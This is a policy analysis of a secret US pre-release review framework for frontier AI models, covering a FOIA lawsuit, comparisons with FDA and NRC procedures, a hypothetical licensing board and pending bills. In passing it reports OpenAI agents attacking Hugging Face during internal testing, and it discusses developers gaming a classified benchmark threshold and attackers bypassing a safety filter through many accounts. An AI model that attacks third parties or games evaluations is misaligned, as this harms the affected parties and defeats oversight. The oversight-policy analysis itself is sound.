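### The testers stop publishing

The first dispute was about test results. According to ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the June instruction that stopped CAISI's public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

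That worry is a good reason to withhold a report on an unreleased model that can break into systems nobody has repaired yet. It is a weaker reason to stop reporting on models anyone can buy or download, such as DeepSeek's, because attackers can test those themselves. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

### A document that companies could read but not photograph

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents or name anyone who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Policymakers had expected to see details because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

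The next day officials went through the text with selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to work largely from memory.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of August 4. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The classified benchmark may set the threshold. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several parts of the administration would review it. Models that anyone can download are exempt, but officials told companies they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

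Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This saves the government from testing a version that will soon change, but the review could miss dangers that appear earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was still testing the models internally. The framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, according to the September *Scoop*.

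The government had already been reviewing models without a finished framework. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model later that month (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, OSTP, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws.

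The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than the usual 20 working days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and release any non-exempt records by September 30. It argued that every new model is reviewed under rules outsiders cannot see, so information released a year later would be nearly useless.

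OSTP responded by mid-September with 132 pages, almost all blacked out. The group gave them to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who found little in them except that the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms that GOLD EAGLE gives companies, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on October 30 the government refused to release any of the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on November 2. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld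 all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | Classified information; another secrecy statute; privilege |
| Draft executive order of May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privilege |
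| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance for early access | 46 | Classified information; another secrecy statute; confidential business information |

The list includes no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. By early December the court did not appear to have ruled on the government's grounds.

Those grounds are weakest for the framework itself. The White House official described it in August as unclassified, and officials had shown it to company staff, though they may since have classified all or part of it. The secrecy statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. It isn't obvious why it would cover rules the government wrote. The privilege for officials' debate before a decision fits a finished document poorly, but the government also claims the privilege for presidential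 communications, which can cover final documents.

The government has a better case for keeping the names of the trusted partners secret. It compiled them from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence, and publishing them would show hackers who holds the most capable models. But outsiders would need the names to check whether officials had favoured their friends. Publishing the selection criteria would help with that problem without identifying any customers.

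Privilege is a standard ground for withholding a draft order and legal advice, but the government identified no other record of its legal authority. It may not need a statute to accept models that companies submit voluntarily, but it has not made that argument in public.

### Which secrets each side is defending

The strongest argument for secrecy concerns the benchmark. A foreign intelligence service that read it could learn which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous and perhaps which it has overlooked. A developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it. British testers keep their questions private for a similar reason.

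No official seems to have made the argument about gaming in detail, and the order's design weakens it. Officials may share their assessments with AI developers "as appropriate", so the companies with the most to gain from gaming the benchmark may be among the first to learn how it works. The system is also voluntary, so for a developer that wants to avoid review, not requesting it is easier than gaming the benchmark. Gaming would be a more serious concern if Congress made review compulsory.

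Protect Democracy is asking for the review procedure, not the benchmark or the threshold. It wants to know who takes part, on what terms, and how officials decide who gets early access. An adversary could learn little from a rule on how long a review lasts or which office conducts it. Officials could black out any sensitive passages, such as how the government stores a model. The government says that no part of the 60 pages can be separated and released, which is hard to accept when the framework's outline has already appeared in the press. A judge could settle the question by reading the seven pages in private, as FOIA allows.

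The group also argues that secret rules harm people who have to make decisions now. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) quotes sworn statements from several of them. California state senator Josh Becker, who was considering a bill on AI safety standards, wrote that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Griff Bohm, whose firm invests in companies that check AI systems for safety, argued that investors can put a price on a burdensome regulation but not on an unknown one. Arthur Rothrock runs a legal software company that lost access to Anthropic's models on June 12 without notice. Rothrock cannot find out whether competitors are among the roughly 100 organisations reported to have early access, or how to apply for it.

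Some of these witnesses have money at stake, and Protect Democracy has long opposed the administration's use of executive power. But smaller AI developers have made the same complaint outside court. They worry that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules to their own advantage, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and the right want the text published.

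Most small developers probably have nothing to fear from the review itself, as the administration could point out, because their models are unlikely to be covered. That doesn't help a company that depends on someone else's covered model, as Rothrock's does, or one that is trying to work out whether the model it is training will be covered.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to help. On August 26, OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face attack, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. Protect Democracy points out that the people working to prevent a repeat cannot know whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. They might duplicate the government's work, or wrongly assume that it is already handling the problem.

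Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) calls for rigorous testing of frontier models for safety and security, so its criticism is not an objection to reviewing models.

### Who the testers answer to

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the testing centre, now CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials who wanted anonymity to protect staff still working there. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

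The centre was already weak. Its director lost the job in April, days after being hired, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement is a poor way to get the benefits because no written rules set out what the White House may ask for or change. When the centre published its evaluations, outsiders could at least compare its scores with their own. Now that it has stopped publishing them, they could not tell if a finding had been softened.

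### Three reviews compared

The table compares the AI framework, the P3CO panel and the ITPRB on nine items common to any review. The ITPRB column shows what the policy requires, because the ITPRB has yet to publish anything.

| Item | Frontier AI framework | P3CO review | ITPRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and criteria | Partly public: the order, but not the framework or the benchmark | Public | Partly public: the policy, but the panel writes its own charter and criteria |
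| Membership | Partly public: the offices involved, but not the reviewers | Secret, except the chair | Panel must provide names, but the policy does not specify to whom |
| Pending cases | Secret, unless a developer announces one | Secret | No duty to publish |
| Application | Secret | Partly public: funded projects only | No duty to publish |
| Discussion | Secret | Secret | No duty to publish |
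| Vote | None: the NSA director decides whether a model is covered, in private | Partly public: findings, but no count | Partly public: recommendations once a year, but no count |
| Reasons | Secret | Partly public: one reason for two approvals | Optional |
| Conditions | Secret, unless a developer announces them | Partly public: that they existed, but no list | No duty to publish |
| Follow-up | Secret | Partly public, through GAO's audit | No duty to publish |

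The AI framework is the most closed of the three, and the first row matters most. Defenders of the P3CO panel could at least point to the earlier public debate over its rules, but the AI framework had none. Three companies commented on a draft, while interested scientists, legislators and allied governments had no text to comment on. Even a well-run private review would be hard to defend under these conditions, because nobody outside could judge whether officials were asking the right questions.

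Some of the other gaps exist because the review, by design, produces no verdicts or conditions to publish. Officials could still publish which released models the NSA had classed as covered and whether the government had tested them before release. That would reveal little of the benchmark's content, though a long enough list would let people guess roughly where the threshold lies.

The AI review also depends on companies, much as the P3CO panel depended on NIH. The ITPRB may audit projects that researchers declare exempt, but the AI order provides no check on developers that never ask whether their models are covered. The NSA could run its benchmark on a model after release, but by then the 30 days would serve no purpose.

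FACA is unlikely to make the process public, because the order assigns the decisions to federal officials. It could apply if the administration relied on a standing group of companies for collective advice. Companies that comment separately probably do not count as a committee, so the three that commented on the draft could influence the rules without anyone having to announce a meeting or keep minutes.

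## Which parts of a frontier AI review could be open

The US framework for frontier AI keeps its rules secret along with sensitive information. Other American regulators also handle trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they do much of their work in public. When the FDA consults outside experts on a new drug, the public can hear about the drug's benefits and harms, and only the experts hear how the company makes it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets some opponents of a proposed reactor read material that is withheld from the general public.

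### How the drug regulator holds a meeting

FDA officials can put a difficult drug application to an advisory committee. The members are outside experts, so FACA applies.

1. The FDA announces the meeting in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead.
2. The company and the FDA's reviewers write briefing papers. The company marks what it considers a trade secret or confidential, and the FDA decides whether to accept the marking.
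3. The FDA posts the papers, without those passages, at least two business days before the meeting.
4. The company and the reviewers present their cases. Members of the public can speak in a hearing that normally lasts at least an hour.
5. If members need to hear something confidential, such as a manufacturing process, the FDA closes that part of the meeting.
6. Members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can copy a senior colleague. Each then states their vote and reasons for the record.
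7. FDA officials decide, and may go against the committee.

In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The briefing papers included a review by FDA statistician Tristan Massie, who did not think the trials showed a benefit. When the FDA asked whether the one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, nobody voted yes, ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on the different ground that it cleared a protein from the brain. Three committee members resigned, and Congress investigated. The committee could not stop the approval, but the public could see that the FDA had acted against its advice.

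For decades the FDA kept its refusal letters confidential, so the public often knew only what the company chose to disclose. In September 2025 it announced that it would publish new letters soon after sending them, with trade secrets removed.

Little in a drug trial would help anyone do harm, so the FDA mostly has to protect commercial secrets. Meetings about an AI model's hacking ability would have to be closed to the public more often.

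### How the nuclear regulator lets opponents in

People living near a proposed nuclear plant can ask for a hearing on its license, but some of the evidence might help a saboteur. Congress created a category called Safeguards Information for unclassified details of nuclear plant security, which are exempt from disclosure under FOIA. No such category covers unclassified methods for enhancing a virus or misusing an AI model.

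The procedure below comes from the NRC's hearing notices up to 2025. An executive order in May 2025 directed the commission to rewrite its rules, including those on hearings, by late 2026, so the details may have changed.

1. The company files its application with a public version. For each commercial secret it wants to protect, it swears a statement explaining why.
2. The NRC announces the application. People whom the project affects have 60 days to request a hearing.
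3. Anyone who needs the sensitive parts to prepare an objection has 10 days to ask for them, and must explain why the public version is not enough.
4. NRC staff decide within another 10 days. For Safeguards Information they also require a background check with fingerprints.
5. People who get access sign a nondisclosure agreement. They then have 25 days to file objections based on what they have read.
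6. Someone whom the staff refuse can appeal to a judge at the agency, and the company can challenge a decision to grant access.
7. A board, usually of three judges, hears the dispute in public but closes the sensitive parts. It can issue a full decision to the parties and a redacted one to everyone else.

This lets an opponent examine the sensitive evidence, which neither the P3CO panel nor the AI framework allows. But access is not guaranteed. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a group opposed to storing spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, wanted a closed hearing on the NRC's analysis of a terrorist attack. The commission refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011.

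The nuclear timetable would also be too slow for AI. An opponent could spend two months getting access and writing objections, and by then a developer might have a newer model. An AI review body would need to clear a group of critics in advance.

### An invented application

Suppose Congress sets up a seven-member board to license frontier models. On March 1 a developer, Tarn, applies to release its model Tarn 5. The board's testers have asked novices to break into 20 practice networks. Those using the model got into 11, and those without it got into 3. After 30 days the board approves the release, 5 to 2. For the first 60 days Tarn may supply the model only to security teams, who can use it to find and fix flaws. After that it may sell the model to the public, with a filter that blocks harmful requests.

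The table applies the nine items common to any review. The first three columns show what the public learns and when.

| Item | On filing | At the decision | A year later | Members only | Vetted outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and criteria | Criteria and rating scale | Any change since filing | Revised criteria | Next round's test questions | Past questions and the exact cut-off |
| Membership | Names, employers, interests | Who stood aside | New members | Nothing | Full declarations of interest |
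| Pending cases | Case number and date; Tarn's name once it has announced the model | Outcome | Totals, including withdrawn applications | Nothing | Names behind all case numbers |
| Application | One-page summary | Redacted text, with a log of what is missing | Passages whose secrecy has expired | Working attack code | The rest of the file |
| Discussion | Date of the meeting | Main points, without names | Nothing new | The live meeting | A recording |
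| Vote | Nothing | 5 to 2 | How each member voted | Nothing | Members' votes at once |
| Reasons | Nothing | A finding on each criterion, and the dissent | Whether events supported them | Drafts | The confidential annex |
| Conditions | Types of safeguard Tarn proposes | Every condition, without technical details | Changes and waivers | Nothing | Full design of the filter |
| Follow-up | Nothing | Dates of future reports | Incidents, failures and repairs | Nothing | Raw incident files |

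The board rates the help Tarn 5 gives attackers as "significant" on a published scale but does not release the exact scores, 11 and 3. Developers who saw exact scores over several cases would learn where the cut-off lies. The vetted outsiders see the scores and can object if the rating is too generous.

The board publishes each member's vote after a year, so that outsiders can judge the votes by their consequences. Members who have received threats could ask to keep their votes private for longer.

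A log accompanies the redacted application:

| What is missing | Ground | Who asked | Did it affect the decision? | Secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages on how the model combined software flaws | Public safety | Board | Yes | When the software's makers have fixed the flaws, or after 90 days |
| Two pages on training | Trade secret | Tarn | No | After a year |
| Design of the filter | Security of safeguards | Tarn | Yes | When Tarn replaces the filter |
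| Nothing: the board rejected a request to hide the filter's failure rate | Trade secret | Tarn | Yes | Already public |

The fourth column gives readers the same kind of information that METR's table of redactions gave them in the Anthropic case. The last column gives the date on which the passage becomes public unless the board renews the secrecy and adds its reason to the log, so the board has to justify keeping the passage secret.

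The two members who voted no publish an unsigned dissent. In testing, the filter stopped 97 of 100 harmful requests, and the majority thought that was good enough because Tarn closes an account after five blocked requests. If each request has a 3 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 14 per cent. The dissenters reply that an attacker can open ten accounts and make 50 requests, which raises the chance to about 78 per cent. The disagreement depends largely on how hard it is to open a new account. Outside security researchers can test that, and neither side has had to describe an attack.

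The board must publish its reasons, the dissent and the log at least five days before the release. If it has not finished after 30 days, the developer must keep waiting, and the board must publicly explain the delay each week. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that under an OpenAI proposal for compulsory federal testing, developers could release a model if the testers missed their deadline. The requirement would then depend on the testers having enough staff to finish on time. Requiring developers to wait could let an understaffed board hold up harmless products, but Congress would at least see from the weekly explanations that the board needed more staff.

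This design would need legislation because FACA would by default open the meetings of a board that included outside experts. Congress could write a narrow exception for the board's deliberations and create an AI equivalent of Safeguards Information.

### Where the four positions would change the design

Supporters of open meetings would add a public session, modelled on the FDA's, halfway through the 30 days. Before the vote, Tarn would defend its filter, the testers would explain where they disagreed, and anyone could point out how easy it is to open accounts. The session would also draw attention to Tarn 5's usefulness for hacking before security teams had used it to fix anything. A yearly open meeting on the criteria and on models already on sale would avoid most of that danger, but it would come too late to change individual decisions.

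Supporters of confidential review would withhold the vote count, the members' names and probably the dissent. On a panel of seven, colleagues may easily guess who the two dissenters were. But withholding the dissent would be a great loss to the public, because in this case it contains the argument about accounts.

The middle position is roughly what the table describes without its last column. The public would get the same documents, but no independent person could compare the reasons with the recording or check whether a redacted page concerned training.

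Supporters of vetted outsiders would care most about who fills that last column. They would want someone other than Tarn or the board, perhaps a court, to appoint the outsiders for a fixed term. With each decision, the outsiders would publish a short note in which they report whether the published reasons matched the recording and whether anything important was missing. The board could remove hazardous details from the note, but not its conclusion.

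### What the bills would keep confidential

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. They also report that the White House has given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, so some outside checking may begin before any bill passes.

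The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) began as a bipartisan bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised the full text later. The clauses described here come from the July text and may change. The strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed private verifier to assess its safeguards at least every six months.

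| Document | Who gets the full version | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Commerce Department | Redacted report by the time of release |
| Verifier's regular assessment | Developer and Commerce Department | Summary and redacted copy within 30 days |
| Verifier's urgent correction of an earlier assessment | Developer and Commerce Department | No duty to publish |
| Quarterly summary of risks from models used internally | Commerce Department | No duty to publish |
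| Reports of critical safety incidents | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | Anonymous totals in a yearly report to Congress |
| Provisional order suspending a model, for up to 45 days | Developer and congressional committees | No duty to publish |
| Final order suspending a model | Developer and congressional committees | Order, with any redactions explained |

The FRONTIER Act would handle redactions better than the California and New York laws, which leave the full text with the developer. The bill would require the developer to send the regulator an unredacted copy of its model report. State or federal attorneys general, but not journalists or researchers, could challenge a redaction in a verifier's assessment, and the regulator would have 30 days to rule on it. The verifier would have to disclose any important limit on its access, whereas METR had to negotiate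 the right to do so.

The most serious gap is in how the bill handles urgent corrections. A verifier that discovered its favourable assessment was no longer valid would have seven days to tell the developer and the regulator, but the public could go on reading the old assessment for months. Another clause lets a developer postpone its public report while it supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. A model that only selected organisations ever receive on such terms, as some of Anthropic's Mythos models might be, could go without a public report indefinitely. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports from FOIA entirely, including passages that are neither secret nor dangerous.

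The July text is inconsistent about whether officials would see the full report from a separate yearly audit, which would cover any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. One clause gives officials a redacted report, while another requires developers to send them unredacted copies of whatever they publish with redactions. The bill would also require a public register of developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which would at least show who had to be audited.

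Industry objects that the bill exposes too much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice as saying that an earlier draft's audits and data sharing "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets". That risk comes from letting auditors and officials see the files, since the developer would still redact the public version. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, found that redaction is already common practice.

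Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would also rely on private verifiers. Licensing tends to create a record, because under general administrative law an agency that rejects an application usually has to give the applicant its reasons, and the applicant can then go to court. The public would see those reasons only if the bill required their publication, the developer released them, or they came out in a lawsuit.

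The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "increased transparency" but does not specify which results the public would see. Because officials would run the tests, the scores could be easier to obtain under FOIA, unless the bill added an exemption like the FRONTIER Act's.

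In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to require independent audits of models before companies use them internally and again before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), combines confidential filings to the government with a yearly public report of totals. It would also have the government assign some auditors, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets developers hire their own verifiers, so they could choose a lenient one. Yearly totals alone would give the public little information, but the group also wants evaluation results published in documents such as risk reports.

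*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes changes to the existing review under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the classified standard. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision.

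The centres depend on the government, though. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centres would be well placed to find technical errors, but less so to criticise the NSA publicly.

Liu's other proposal is easier to adopt. NIST, the standards agency, would publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. A hospital network could then check whether it qualified, and officials would not have to reveal which organisations already had access.

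### Fast releases

Five developers that each released four models a year would submit 20 applications a year. If each review took 30 days, the board would have one or two under review at any time, a far heavier load than the P3CO panel ever had. The board could save time by examining each developer's general safeguards once a year and reviewing only what had changed in each new model.

Frequent releases also make yearly publication too slow. By the time the public read about Tarn 5's incidents, Tarn might be selling the third model after it. The board could require the follow-up on one model before deciding on the developer's next, with an exception if the new model repairs a dangerous fault in the old one. A risky AI experiment has no release date, so the board would have to set a publication date when it approved the work.

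### When a refusal reveals a capability

If the board announced that it had refused Tarn 5 for being too good at hacking, thieves would learn that the model was worth stealing. Publishing only approvals would not hide the refusal, because anyone could compare them with the list of pending cases. The board could keep such refusals secret only if it also withheld its decisions on harmless cases.

The board could give dangerous models, incomplete applications and withdrawals the same public status, "not approved", so that the status alone would not reveal a danger. After 90 days it would publish which criterion a refused model had failed. The delay would give the developer time to tighten its security and software makers time to fix flaws the model had found. Waiting 90 days might achieve little against biological dangers, so the board could report those refusals in yearly groups instead.

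During the delay, another developer might train a similar model without knowing the danger. The board could warn developers confidentially, provided it logged the warning and let the vetted outsiders see who received it.

### When a rival recognises the model

AISI used colour names to hide the identities of the models in its first results from the public, but competitors would find the models easier to identify. Suppose a report says that "Model B" was released in April and scored 62 per cent on a public test. If only two of the five developers released a model that month, either could run the test on the other's model and work out which one was Model B, while customers still wouldn't know its name.

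For models already on sale, the board would do better to publish the name and remove the details that a rival could not discover by using the product. It would keep Tarn's training method secret but publish its rating and its filter's failure rate under Tarn's name. If a company uses a model only internally, rivals could learn from the rating alone how far ahead the company is. The board could publish that rating under a case number and set a date for adding the name, but there are so few developers that it should assume some rivals will guess whose model it is.
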